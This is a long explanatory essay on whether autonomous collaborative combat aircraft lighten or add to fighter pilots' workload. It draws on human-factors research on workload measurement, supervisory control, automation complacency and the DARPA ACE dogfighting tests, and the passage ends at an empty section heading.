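# Do autonomous wingmen relieve fighter pilots or add to their workload?

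## The pilot, the wingman and how workload is measured

An autonomous wingman is an uncrewed combat aircraft that flies itself and carries out tasks that a pilot in a crewed fighter gives it. The US Air Force calls them collaborative combat aircraft, or CCAs; some European and American papers use the term "autonomous collaborative platforms". Advocates expect them to turn the fighter pilot into a battle manager who sets goals, picks targets and assigns aircraft while others do the manoeuvring. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, reply that directing a machine, checking it and stepping in when it fails is also work.

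People often confuse two kinds of automation in this debate. An AI that flies the pilot's own aircraft takes a task away from the pilot, while an extra aircraft that the pilot must command adds tasks. A finding about one does not apply to the other without further argument.

### A fight beyond visual range

Much of modern air combat takes place beyond visual range, where the pilot knows the enemy only through sensors and the radio. Houck, Whitaker and Kendall (1993), in *An Information Processing Classification of Beyond-Visual-Range Air Intercepts*, analyzed one such fight for the US Air Force. In the scenario, two single-seat F-15C fighters defend a ground target against two bomb-carrying MiG-27s and their four escort fighters. A retired fighter pilot supplied most of the first analysis, and six serving F-15C instructors corrected it.

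Their list has eleven kinds of task, including planning the mission, flying the intercept, firing missiles, defending against attack from any side and getting away afterwards. The rest mostly concern information. The pilot searches with the radar, sorts the contacts it finds, identifies them electronically and copes with jamming, all while talking to the other pilot and to an air weapons controller, a specialist on the ground or in a radar aircraft who watches the whole area.

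The pilot has little time for any of this. The two sides close at about 20 nautical miles a minute, so an enemy who appears at 80 miles arrives in four minutes. The missile phase begins at roughly 20 miles and lasts about a minute.

The pilots' tasks change as they approach the enemy. During the opening patrol, the two F-15Cs fly a racetrack pattern that keeps one radar pointing at the threat. Flying, navigating and holding formation are mostly routine, and the controller tells the pilots where to look. Once they turn towards the enemy, they rely on their own sensors. They have to decide which formation to attack and whether to press on or break off, and work out whether they are already under attack. Flying also becomes harder, because the angle and distance of the approach determine who gets the better shot. After the missile phase, the survivors either fight at close range or move away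 and attack again.

The F-15C pilot of that period had to build a three-dimensional picture mentally from separate displays and the radio. The radar display, on the left of the cockpit, showed direction and distance, with height only as digits. The warning receiver, on the right, showed when an enemy radar had found the aircraft. The pilot's own radar refreshed every two or three seconds, but the controller's refreshed every ten to fifteen. A contact slow enough to be a bomber at one moment might look like a fighter at the next, and people tend to hold on to the first interpretation that the evidence supported. In later fighters, sensor fusion software does part of this job by combining reports from several sensors into one track for each object.

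The pilot seeks situation awareness, which means knowing what is around you, what it means and what it will do next. Houck and colleagues judged that maintaining it in such a fight can take all of a pilot's mental resources. They drew on the psychologist Christopher Wickens's model, in which these resources are limited and divided into separate pools. Two tasks that need the same pool, such as reading two displays, interfere with each other more than two that need different pools, such as reading a display while listening. When the tasks demand more than the pilot has, performance falls or the pilot sheds load by ignoring the information sources that usually yield least or by relying on rules of thumb. These shortcuts often work in a typical fight but can be disastrous in an unusual one.

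On this account, pilots are limited mainly by how much information they can interpret, and flying takes up much of that capacity only late in the intercept. An AI flying the pilot's own jet would therefore free more capacity in the last minutes than during the patrol. A wingman that reports what its sensors detect would add to the work of interpretation, because it gives the pilot one more source to reconcile with the others.

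### The wingmen on order

A CCA is a large jet-powered drone. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025) lists air-to-air combat, ground attack, electronic warfare, targeting and reconnaissance as possible missions. According to the report, the Air Force estimates that a CCA would cost roughly a third as much as a crewed fighter.

On 17 June 2026 the Air Force awarded General Atomics and Anduril production contracts for at least 150 aircraft by the end of the decade, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*. General Atomics builds the FQ-42 Vengeance and Anduril builds the FQ-44 Fury; the prototypes have a Y before the designation. In September, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink announced a goal of at least 500 autonomous aircraft in service by 2032, as Stassis (2026)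 reported in *Vengeance and Fury*. The eventual fleet may number around 1,000.

The Air Force is buying the software that flies these aircraft separately from the airframes, which are already on order. That software will largely determine how much attention a wingman needs. Anduril, Shield AI and Collins Aerospace are competing to supply it, and the Air Force intends to choose one of them in summer 2027.

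F-22 pilots are due to be the first to command CCAs from the air, according to *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026). *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) describes the first such flight, in early October 2026, with one F-22 and one YFQ-44A. *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* (Singsit, 2026) reports a test launch of an air-to-air missile by the other CCA design.

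Nobody has fixed the number of wingmen per pilot. The fleet of 1,000 was based on a 2023 planning assumption of two CCAs for each of about 500 advanced fighters. Trevithick mentions proposals for three to eight per fighter, and Penney (2022), in *Crewed-Uncrewed Teaming*, cited industry studies that arrived at six or seven. A pilot who can handle the workload with two aircraft might be unable to with eight, so any claim about relief needs to specify the number of wingmen.

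As a matter of policy, a human operator will make every decision to release a CCA's weapons, according to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*. However well a wingman finds and follows a target, someone must still judge the case before it shoots. In the formations now planned, that person will often be the fighter pilot, who must also watch a radar and a warning receiver.

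### Workload and four ways to measure it

Workload is the demand that tasks place on a person's limited attention and effort. It differs from performance, because two pilots may fly the same approach equally well while only one has capacity to spare. Researchers can't observe spare capacity directly, so they estimate it in four ways.

The simplest way to measure workload is to ask the person who did the task. In NASA's Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), people rate a task they have just done on six scales from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, own performance, effort and frustration. The raw score is the average of the six ratings. The weighted score gives more weight to the scales that the person says contribute more to workload.

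Mansikka and Virtanen (2026), in *Streamlining NASA Task Load Index for Simulated Fighter Missions*, collected these ratings from 20 combat-ready F/A-18 pilots after 716 simulated beyond-visual-range missions. The mean workload score was 43.2 raw and 47.0 weighted. Most of that gap probably comes from physical demand, which pilots rated very low (about 14 on average, against 52 for mental demand) and weighted least. The scoring method can therefore change the result for the same missions by nearly four points, which is a good reason not to compare a raw score from one experiment with a weighted score from another.

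Individual ratings also varied widely around the averages, with mental demand rated anywhere from 10 to 90. Of the six scales, mental demand, time pressure and frustration rose and fell together, while effort and own performance formed a second group that varied largely independently of the first. In the standard questionnaire, the total workload score is lower when a pilot thinks the mission went well. A new display could therefore lower the score by making pilots feel less rushed or simply by making them feel more successful, and the total alone doesn't show which happened.

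Researchers can also infer workload from performance. They can score the main task, for instance by how accurately a pilot holds an approach path or how many attackers get through. They can also add a minor secondary task, such as answering a tone, and time the replies. Slow or missing replies suggest that the main task leaves the pilot little spare capacity. But the secondary task may itself disturb the main one, and in a combat simulation pilots will sensibly ignore it when they get busy.

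Body signals can be recorded continuously without interrupting the pilot. Some researchers measure the interval between heartbeats, which tends to shorten under mental load, while others record brain activity or eye movements. Fear and hard turns also raise the heart rate, so the signal is harder to interpret in a real aircraft than in a simulator. In *Comparison of NASA-TLX scale, Modified Cooper-Harper scale and mean inter-beat interval*, Mansikka, Virtanen and Harris compared ratings with heartbeat intervals for operational F/A-18C pilots flying instrument approaches of varying difficulty in a training device. Summing up such work, Mansikka and Virtanen consider ratings as sensitive and reliable as physiological measures for fighter pilots, especially in simulators.

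A task model estimates workload without putting a pilot in a cockpit. The analyst lists the steps of a mission, gives each a duration and an estimated demand on seeing, hearing, thinking and handling controls, and adds up the demands of steps that overlap. The analyst can therefore estimate the workload of commanding four wingmen before anyone has built the cockpit. The estimate depends on how complete and accurate the list is, and it will be too low if the model leaves out the pilot's doubts about what a wingman is doing.

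These methods can disagree even when none of them is faulty. A pilot under growing pressure may work harder to keep performance level, so workload ratings rise while scores on the main task stay the same. Performance can also be poor when workload is low, as Mansikka, Virtanen and Harris (2019) found in *Dissociation Between Mental Workload, Performance, and Task Awareness in Pilots of High Performance Aircraft*. Pilots flew two simple and two complex tasks in a virtual training device while the researchers measured heart activity, performance and, for the complex tasks, awareness of the tactical goals. Where awareness was low, performance and workload were both low. A plausible explanation is that these pilots were at ease because they had lost track of what the situation demanded.

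Low workload scores can be particularly misleading in research on wingmen. Suppose a pilot hands a sector of the sky to two CCAs and stops thinking about it. The pilot's heart rate falls and they report low workload on the questionnaire, whether the wingmen have the sector under control or are chasing a decoy. Lower workload is an improvement only if performance and situation awareness don't decline with it.

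### Relief compared with what

To relieve someone is to lighten a load relative to some other load, and participants in this debate have different ones in mind.

One baseline for measuring workload is the same pilot flying alone. Compared with flying alone, every order to a wingman and every check on the result adds work. The pilot's total workload can still fall if the wingman takes over one of the pilot's tasks, such as searching part of the sky, and needs less attention than that task did.

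Fighters seldom fight alone, so a second baseline is the pilot who leads human wingmen. Penney expected pilots to manage CCAs much as they would lead a crewed formation. Leading is already demanding. In the F-15C fight that Houck and colleagues analysed, the leader has to merge the wingman's picture with his own even when the two conflict. For example, he may have to work out whether the contact straight ahead at 20,000 feet is the same aircraft his wingman sees at that height from another angle. But a human wingman who knows the plan needs few words during the patrol, searches his own sector and speaks up when he finds something. By this standard, a machine that needed more prompting would be a burden, however well it flew. The comparison also requires measures that fit a group. *Situation Awareness, Workload and Performance*, by Harris, Mansikka and Virtanen, bases its measures on the observation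 that pilots work as part of a team.

Planners often consider a third quantity, the pilot's workload per target destroyed. Air Force officials want CCAs for what they call mass, meaning enough aircraft and weapons to fight a large opponent. By the per-target measure, a wingman is worthwhile whenever the formation achieves more for each unit of the pilot's attention, even if the pilot is busier than before.

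To show how far these standards can diverge, this invented example counts the seconds of full attention that a ten-minute (600-second) fight requires of the pilot.

| The pilot's situation | Attention required | Targets destroyed | Attention per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying alone | 360 s | 2 | 180 s |
| Leading two human wingmen | 480 s | 4 | 120 s |
| Commanding two autonomous wingmen | 420 s | 4 | 105 s |
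| Commanding four autonomous wingmen | 570 s | 6 | 95 s |

In this experiment, whether two autonomous wingmen relieved the pilot or added to the workload depends on the comparison. They required a minute more of the pilot's attention than flying alone, but a minute less than two human wingmen. They also required less attention per target than either alternative.

The 120 seconds per target for the human formation include only the leader's attention. Penney describes the American air force as short of pilots, and an air force in that position has reason to count the wingmen's attention too. Doing so makes the comparison even more favorable to autonomous wingmen.

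With four autonomous wingmen, the pilot is now busy for a minute and a half longer than the leader of the human formation, while attention per target falls to an average of 95 seconds, the lowest in the table. Only 30 seconds of the ten minutes remain free. If the enemy starts jamming and the pilot needs a full minute to work out how to respond, the pilot has to drop another task, and the average doesn't show which one.

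## The case that autonomy turns pilots into battle managers

In May 2019 DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, launched the Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme to automate dogfighting, the close turning fight in which the two sides can see each other. The agency gave two reasons in its announcement, *Training AI to Win a Dogfight* (2019): machines react faster than people, and a pilot who no longer has to manoeuvre can concentrate on the larger battle.

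The idea of turning pilots into managers is older than ACE. In *Air Combat Simulation and Training*, Javorsek (2021), an Air Force colonel who was then managing ACE, quoted a 2018 Pentagon roadmap that called for each operator to control several uncrewed systems, which would shift the human role "from operator towards mission manager".

### Which tasks move to the machine

DARPA's *ACE*, the programme's official description, splits the work of a fight into two levels. A human may plan the engagement, choose and rank the targets and decide which weapon suits each one, while software handles the manoeuvring and tactics of the individual duel. In the F-15C fight that Houck and colleagues analysed, the pilot would still decide whether to attack the bombers or their escorts, and with which weapons. The software would work out the turns, speed and height needed to reach a firing position.

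There is good evidence that software can do the manoeuvring. In August 2020 eight teams entered programs in DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials, where simulated F-16s fought each other with guns only. The winning program then beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five of their simulated fights, according to TWZ's *AI-Controlled F-16s Are Now Working As A Team In DARPA's Virtual Dogfights*. By February 2021 pairs of AI-flown F-16s were fighting a single enemy in simulation, using a missile as well as guns, with restrictions on lines of fire to avoid hitting friendly aircraft.

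In December 2022 the software flew a real aircraft, the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes how algorithms from four developers flew it against simulated enemies with a safety pilot on board. The programme manager reported no major problems, though some results differed from those in simulation. Edwards Air Force Base later reported that safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during dogfights there.

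Aviation has seen this kind of transfer before. Penney (2022), in *Five Imperatives for Developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft for Teaming Operations*, recalls that the F-4's designers doubted one person could fly it, run its radar, read the scope and fire its missiles, so they added a second cockpit for someone to manage the sensors and weapons. Its successor, the F-15, needed only one pilot because better cockpit design and computing had taken over part of the second person's work.

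The strongest case for relief is that a pilot has limited attention, that manoeuvring uses up much of it in a close fight, and that software can now manoeuvre at least as well as a person. A pilot who hands manoeuvring over to software can spend that attention on decisions that Penney expects people to keep making better than software, such as what to do when the enemy does something nobody planned for.

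But the tasks left to the pilot still take effort, because choosing a target requires keeping track of the fight, which Houck and colleagues found very demanding.

### Trust as the condition

DARPA said in its 2019 announcement that dogfights should be rare in future, but it started with them because it wanted the AI to train as human pilots do. New fighter pilots learn to dogfight as soon as they can take off, navigate and land, because it tests their skill and shows others how far to rely on them. A dogfight is also easier to judge than a battle spread over hundreds of miles, because it has a clear objective, a measurable outcome and firm physical limits.

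Trust matters for workload because delegating a task frees attention only if the pilot stops attending to it. A pilot who doubts the software will follow every turn and stay ready to take over, and may end up as busy as before. Penney warns that distrust leads pilots to micromanage their autonomous wingmen. She also warns that a pilot who trusts the machine too much may go along with behaviour that harms the mission. DARPA therefore aimed to match pilots' trust to what the software can do.

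Javorsek planned to make the fights harder only after pilots were confident that the software could handle simple and predictable ones. In an announcement by DARPA (2020), Tim Grayson, who ran the office responsible for ACE, described the programme as "ultimately focused on developing a protocol for teaching humans to trust autonomy".

Because of that aim, the researchers recorded pilots' body signals in L-29 jet trainers for clues to whether they trusted the AI. SoarTech, the contractor for this work, also planned an interface through which the pilot could act as mission commander, but it mainly studied trust in the dogfighting software. A pilot can trust an autopilot completely and still have too much to do, so high trust would not show that the workload was manageable.

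### An autopilot and a wingman

In DARPA's description of ACE, the pilot attends to the wider mission while the pilot's own aircraft and the accompanying drones handle their own tactics. Automating the pilot's aircraft and adding autonomous drones are separate changes, but in the ACE tests the AI flew the aircraft that the pilot sat in.

A little algebra shows why the results don't simply carry over to CCAs. Let *W* be the attention that a fight requires of a pilot who flies alone and by hand. If an AI takes over the manoeuvring, the pilot no longer needs the attention *m* that it took, but needs attention *s* to supervise the AI. The total is *W − m + s*, which is less than *W* if *m* is greater than *s*.

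Now suppose the pilot flies by hand and commands *n* wingmen. They take over some of the pilot's jobs, such as searching a sector, which reduces the pilot's workload by *r*. Each wingman also adds *c* to the workload because it needs the pilot's attention. The pilot's total workload is *W − r + nc*, which is lower than when flying alone only if *r* is greater than *nc*.

The ACE flights are evidence that *m* can be saved, and monitoring experiments can measure *s*. The flights provide only partial evidence about *c*. A wingman that can dogfight unaided saves the pilot from steering it, but the pilot still has to choose its task, read its reports and deal with its mistakes. A duel between an AI and a single opponent doesn't show how long that work takes, and it provides no information about *r*.

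In the invented ten-minute fight used earlier, a lone pilot needs 360 seconds of attention. If manoeuvring accounts for 100 of these, and an AI in the cockpit takes it over but needs 40 seconds of supervision, the total falls to 300. If two wingmen instead take over searches worth 80 seconds but need 70 seconds of attention each, the total rises to 420, even if they fly flawlessly. A pilot with both the AI and the wingmen would again need 360 seconds.

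ACE's planners seem to have hoped that an AI in the cockpit would free pilots to manage wingmen, but it would help too late for much of that work. Dogfighting software saves attention at close range, in the phase that DARPA expects to be rare, whereas many of the orders and reports come earlier, beyond visual range. A successor programme at DARPA extends the work to fights beyond visual range, but it demonstrates the results on uncrewed aircraft, so its main benefit is likely to be better wingmen.

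The pilots who will command the first CCAs also have to fly their own aircraft. John Clark, the head of Lockheed Martin's advanced projects division, Skunk Works, described the intended user as a pilot flying a fighter while working with four to eight CCAs, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lockheed Working on Tech to Integrate F-35 with CCAs*. Michael Atwood, a vice president at General Atomics, once flew in a jet with a drone-control tablet. In TWZ's *Skunk Works Tests See AI-Enabled L-29 Jets Fly*, he recalls that it was "really hard to fly the airplane", let alone operate its weapons and think about another aircraft.

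The 2024 test that gave that article its title came closer to the wingman case than ACE had. A battle manager aboard an L-39 jet used a touchscreen to assign targets to two AI-flown L-29s, which then worked together to defeat two mock enemy jets with simulated weapons. This division of labour between human and machine works in the air, at least on a small scale. But a battle manager in the two-seat L-39 can leave the flying to someone else, while an F-22 pilot flies alone. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the pilot in the October 2026 flight gave high-level directives to a single FQ-44.

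### The argument from the four-ship

Fighter pilots already command other aircraft, which gives supporters of CCAs a better argument than the dogfighting results do. The leader of a four-ship, a formation of four fighters, directs three wingmen with brief orders while also flying a jet. Supporters argue that a pilot who can lead three people this way could also lead three or four machines that follow the same orders.

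Two Raytheon specialists, both retired Air Force officers, made this case to TWZ in October 2022. Jason Clark wanted communicating with drones to take pilots no more effort than communicating with human wingmen. Steve Fino, a former F-15C pilot, thought a machine would recognize spoken orders fairly easily because pilots take their vocabulary from a tactics manual. He conceded that an excited pilot might not stick to that vocabulary and that a poor radio link would cause trouble. In their project, one pilot had been "essentially controlling" four drones in a combat-relevant mission.

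Equal effort is a modest goal. Even if Raytheon reached it, a pilot leading three drones would be as busy as one leading three people, and much busier than one flying alone.

Even that depends on how good the wingmen are. Penney distinguishes two ways of leading. With descriptive control, the leader names the objective and lets the wingman choose the method. A leader busy with one enemy may, for instance, send an experienced wingman to investigate an unknown contact alone. With directive control, the leader gives exact orders, such as "abort", which tells a novice to make a hard 180-degree turn in afterburner. This is hard work because the leader has to watch the wingman closely, imagine the view from the other cockpit and practically fly the mission for them.

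Brief orders are enough only because the wingman provides so much else without being asked. The first two columns of this table draw mainly on Penney's account of human formations and what CCAs would need. The third gives the probable burden on the pilot when a CCA falls short.

| What a good human wingman supplies | What a machine needs to match it | What the pilot must otherwise do |
|---|---|---|
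| Knowledge of the plan, from shared training and the briefing | Software that contains the mission's aims, priorities and limits | Spell out each order |
| The same understanding of the situation | A shared picture of the battle, constantly updated | Compare two pictures and settle the differences |
| An "unable" with a reason, or a better suggestion | Prompt replies that give a cause | Notice that nothing has happened and find out why |
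| A warning of an attack that the leader hasn't seen | Good judgement about when to interrupt | Watch that direction too, or sift needless alerts |
| Sensible action when the radio fails, by prior agreement | A fallback plan that the pilot knows | Guess what the wingman is doing |
| An admission of a mistake | Software that checks the wingman's own performance | Look for errors |

Admitting mistakes may be the hardest of these to reproduce. A human wingman who has misread a contact can realize it and say so by radio. Penney notes that autonomous teammates can't explain their reasoning as a person can, and that learning programs may fail badly in conditions unlike those they trained on. She proposes a second program to monitor the first. It would record minor faults for the ground crew, alert the pilot to serious ones much as an engine-fire light does and, in the worst case, take the wingman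 out of the fight. The monitor could probably catch a broken sensor or corrupted data. It is less clear how it would catch a wingman that is following the wrong aircraft with high confidence, since the monitor may have no better information than the wingman.

Penney also sees a conflict between the two ways of leading, an example of what human-factors researchers call the ironies of automation. A CCA is most likely to need exact orders when the situation is new or confusing, but that is also when the pilot is overloaded and would most like to name an objective and leave the rest to the machine.

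Autonomous wingmen would have some advantages over human ones. A squadron always has novices, who take years to train, whereas a replacement CCA with current software is as skilled as the aircraft it replaces. If that software was good, a leader would never have to guide a beginner through a fight, but every wingman in the formation would share any flaw in it.

Much also depends on how the information reaches the pilot. The engineers who developed the Sidewinder, a heat-seeking missile, at first wanted a gauge to show whether the missile had found its target. A test pilot objected that he would have to take his eyes off the enemy to read it, so they switched to a tone. Penney wants designers to take the same care with CCAs. She opposes simply strapping a tablet into the cockpit, because it would draw the pilot's eyes away from the other displays. Fino agreed that a tablet wasn't ideal but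 said it was quicker to test than new software for the aircraft.

### Who says what, and on what evidence

The most direct official claim that autonomy reduces pilots' workload came from Maj. Gen. Joseph Kunkel, the Air Force's director of force design, on 28 January 2025. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Now CCAs Can Do Things 'We Didn't Think Were Possible'*, he said that one fighter could control more drones than the service had expected, and that this took only simple algorithms with "a little bit of AI sprinkled in". He also said the Air Force had reduced workload enough for pilots to use the drones very effectively.

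Kunkel named no baseline for the reduction in workload. Workload may have fallen compared with an earlier way of controlling the drones and still be higher than in a fighter without any. He gave no workload scores, number of pilots or description of the task, and said that the number of drones per fighter was classified. He also cannot have relied on flights by the two designs now in production. In June 2025, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *'Kill More, Die Less'* reported that both prototypes were in ground testing before a first flight that summer. The same article describes a unit at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada whose job was to work out how pilots and CCAs should fight together.

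Lt. Gen. Luke Cropsey, the military deputy in the Air Force's acquisition office, sounded more worried on 1 December 2026. Trevithick reported that he told a conference on simulation and training that the service risked "drowning people in the data once we get it all connected". Cropsey was warning of a problem the service could still prevent, and he wanted commanding CCAs to be like using a smartphone, which is complex inside but simple to operate. He, too, offered no measurements, and when he spoke of a "massive cognitive load" already overwhelming operators, he was speaking generally, not about pilots who had commanded CCAs.

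These statements are compatible, because Kunkel was mainly concerned with how hard the drones are to control, and Cropsey with how much information they and other sources send back. A good menu can reduce an order to a few touches, but each extra wingman still brings sensors whose data a person or software has to interpret. If interpretation is what limits pilots, as Houck and colleagues thought, Cropsey's problem is harder to solve.

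The proposed number of wingmen has gone up. Frank Kendall, then Air Force secretary, started with three to five per crewed aircraft, and by September 2024 he was talking about "bigger numbers than that", according to Janes. Jim Taiclet, Lockheed's chief executive, said on an earnings call in January 2025 that an F-35 could already control up to eight wingmen.

None of these officials published workload measurements to support a ratio. Taiclet's figure also comes from a company that builds the F-35 and, in 2024, was interested in the next round of CCA contracts. Showing that an F-35 can send orders to eight drones is much easier than showing that its pilot can use all eight well while under attack.

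Penney's figure of six or seven, taken from industry studies, applies to wingmen tied to one fighter. She thinks the number could be much higher if the drones served the whole force under an air battle manager, or if a swarm took orders as a single unit. A separate battle manager might well reduce the fighter pilot's workload, but only by commanding the drones in the pilot's place.

Penney works at the Mitchell Institute, a think tank that argues for buying CCAs in large numbers. Defence companies sponsor it, as Defense One's *Robot wingmen vs. China* points out, and it is an affiliate of the Air & Space Forces Association, which publishes Air & Space Forces Magazine. In a wargame that the institute ran in July 2023, three teams could choose among ten types of CCA costing between $2 million and $40 million each. They preferred the cheaper ones and asked for hundreds on the first day of the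 conflict alone. The institute's Mark Gunzinger concluded that the Air Force would need thousands. Although a tabletop exercise like this can suggest how many drones a campaign would use, it can't show how many a pilot can command.

The institute's sponsors stand to gain from large orders, so there is reason for some caution about its numbers. But Penney is more critical on workload than one might expect. She complains that the Air Force and its contractors have concentrated on making drones fly and fight and neglected how they will work with people. She says the AlphaDogfight victory was "totally independent of any teaming behaviors". She warns that pilots won't find CCAs useful if managing them interferes with the main mission.

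She also cites the Air Force's Scientific Advisory Board, which in 2022 considered a degree of autonomy necessary to achieve "acceptable pilot workload". This claim is more cautious than Kunkel's, since an acceptable workload can still be higher than that of a pilot without drones. Some pilots may think the extra work is worth it. Defense News (2026) reported that when Kendall asked a group developing CCA tactics why there wasn't more resistance, a young fighter pilot answered that the aircraft were "going to save our lives".

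## Why supervising automation creates work of its own

In what researchers call supervisory control, a machine does the task while a person directs it, monitors it and steps in when needed. They studied it in power stations, chemical plants and airliners long before anyone planned to build CCAs. Much of their work suggests that supervision takes little effort most of the time and a great deal at a few moments, so average workload can hide the peaks.

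### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic statement of the argument that supervising automation creates work of its own. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial plants but included some examples from the flight deck.

She argues that a designer who thinks people are unreliable and inefficient will automate as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer couldn't work out how to automate, even if people do them badly or they don't add up to a sensible job. In practice, the operator watches the automatic system and takes over when it goes wrong.

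For a pilot with CCAs, the leftovers might include contacts the software can't identify or enemy behaviour nobody planned for. These events are exceptions, meaning the autonomy can't handle them or handles them wrongly, so the pilot must notice and act.

Bainbridge gave reasons to doubt that people can monitor automation, even though monitoring looks like the easy half of the job. Older experiments had shown that even a highly motivated person can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can alert the operator instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

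Her other, more basic reason is that the operator can't check each decision as the computer makes it, because companies install computers to decide faster than a person and take more into account. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. And if the company thought human judgement inadequate for the decision, it is hard to see why the operator should overrule the computer. Bainbridge proposed having the computer use methods and a speed that the operator can follow, even if other methods would be more efficient. That could put a wingman at a disadvantage in a missile fight that lasts a minute.

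Taking over from automation can also add work, because manual skill fades without use. An experienced operator changes a plant's output smoothly with very few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. After years of monitoring, an experienced operator can end up working like an inexperienced one, and the extra corrections add to the workload when something has already gone wrong. Bainbridge argued that a person taking over needs to be more skilled and less loaded than usual, but automation tends to produce the reverse.

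The operator also needs an up-to-date picture of what the plant is doing, which takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants may come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant is doing. A fighter pilot may have only a few minutes between detecting an enemy and meeting it.

Loss of flying skill matters mainly when an AI flies the pilot's own aircraft. If a wingman fails, the pilot will rarely fly it by remote control and is more likely to give it a new order, send another aircraft or take over its task personally. Each of these requires knowing what the wingman was doing and why, so Bainbridge's point that operators need this knowledge to take over applies to CCAs better than the point about lost skill.

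Her paper is an argument with no experiment of her own, and the studies she cites had mixed results. In one, by Ephrath, a computer aid made overall performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer gave them more to do. But Ephrath and Young found that an autopilot improved control in a complex cockpit simulator, although people did better by hand when they had only one thing to control. Johannsen and Rouse found that pilots with an autopilot planned more deeply when their own aircraft had an emergency, presumably because the autopilot freed them to think, but planned less under abnormal conditions outside the aircraft. The results from the emergencies are good evidence for the battle-manager idea, at least where the autopilot keeps working.

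People may also refuse the help when they need it most. Bainbridge quotes Sinaiko's 1972 observation that operators let a computer assign most of the work when loads were light, but overrode it much more often when loads were heavy. She also knew of a plant where the night shift switched the process to manual unless a manager was present.

### Out of the loop, and too busy to notice

Later researchers tested parts of this argument separately. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied what happens to people's awareness when they stop making the decisions. Mica Endsley, who later became the US Air Force's chief scientist, also wrote the three-part definition of situation awareness.

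Endsley and Kiris had participants do a navigation task with an expert system, a program that recommends or makes decisions. They varied how much control people kept, and then the expert system failed. People with poorer situation awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure. Those who had kept some control kept more of their awareness than those who had handed over everything. The researchers thought the most likely cause of the lost awareness was the change from active to passive processing, since people think less about a decision they only watch than about one they have to make.

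Ratings of workload didn't differ reliably between the levels of automation, so participants lost some awareness without getting clear relief. The task was simple, and participants weren't under fire. Still, the study directly showed that handing over a decision can slow a person down later.

Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, divided automation more finely. People benefited most during normal operation when the machine carried out the chosen action for them, but this help also made it harder to recover when the system failed. A wingman that flies itself to wherever the pilot sends it provides this kind of help.

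An experiment closer to air combat gives a reason to leave some of the action to the pilot. *Task Partitioning Effects in Semi-Automated Human-Machine System Performance* (2014) compared manual control of a simulated targeting task with two degrees of automation. Under partial automation, the computer found and identified the target and the pilot decided whether to release the weapon. Both degrees of automation improved tracking, but participants responded faster to a separate monitoring task when they kept the release decision than when the computer did everything. This result suggests that the Air Force's policy that a human must approve each weapon release from a CCA might also help keep the pilot alert, though the policy is usually discussed as a legal or moral safeguard or as a source of delay.

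People can also miss a failure because they have stopped looking for one. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) describes a test of 40 people on a simple flight simulation in four half-hour sessions. The participants steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine checked for system malfunctions. The routine missed some, which the participants were supposed to catch.

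For some participants, the routine caught the same share of malfunctions throughout, either high or low. For others, the share switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had been steady were substantially worse at catching its misses than people whose automation kept changing. In a further experiment, participants only had to monitor, and they detected the misses very efficiently whether the automation was steady or variable.

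The study compared constant with changing reliability, and some people in the constant group had a poor routine, so the result doesn't simply show that people trust reliable machines too much. The effect appeared only when people had other work, which makes it different from the boredom that worried Bainbridge, where a person fails because too little is happening. Neglecting the monitor may even be a sensible way for a busy person to divide their attention, as long as the misses don't matter much.

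Fighter pilots always have other work, so a wingman that performs steadily through the patrol would encourage its pilot to look elsewhere. Advocates want this, but it would also make the wingman's first serious mistake harder to spot. Making wingmen erratic would be a bad fix, because, as Bainbridge warned, people stop trusting a system whose failure rate is artificially raised to keep them attentive. She preferred machines that fail obviously, and was particularly wary of control systems that compensate for a growing fault and so hide it until nobody can correct it.

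### Relief at the wrong time

Earl Wiener, an American psychologist, studied airline crews in the 1980s as they moved to cockpits with flight management computers. He observed that the automation often reduced work when there was little of it and added work when there was already a lot, a pattern he called "clumsy automation." During the cruise, the computer flew the route and the crew had less to do. Near the airport, a controller might change the runway, and the crew had to look down to reprogram the computer just when they needed to look outside.

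CCAs could easily produce the same pattern. On patrol, wingmen can search and hold formation with few orders. Once the enemy manoeuvres, the pilot has to reassign targets, approve shots and deal with exceptions while also defending the fighter. The example below returns to the invented ten-minute fight, but this time the wingmen save the pilot more work overall than they add.

| Phase | Length | Attention per minute, alone | Attention per minute, with wingmen |
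|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol | 6 min | 26 s | 12 s |
| Approach | 3 min | 50 s | 52 s |
| Missile phase | 1 min | 54 s | 72 s |
| Whole fight | 10 min | 360 s in total | 300 s in total |

The wingmen have cut the total attention the pilot must give by a sixth. But the missile phase now needs 72 seconds of attention per minute, so the pilot must drop something when a mistake may be fatal. An advocate who cites the total as relief and a pilot who calls the wingmen a burden after flying the fight could both be telling the truth.

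Clumsiness is partly a matter of design, so engineers can reduce it. If the pilot can give orders during the patrol that still hold in the missile phase, the pilot can do some of the work while there is attention to spare. How much this helps depends on how well anyone can predict the fight.

### What happens to the spare capacity

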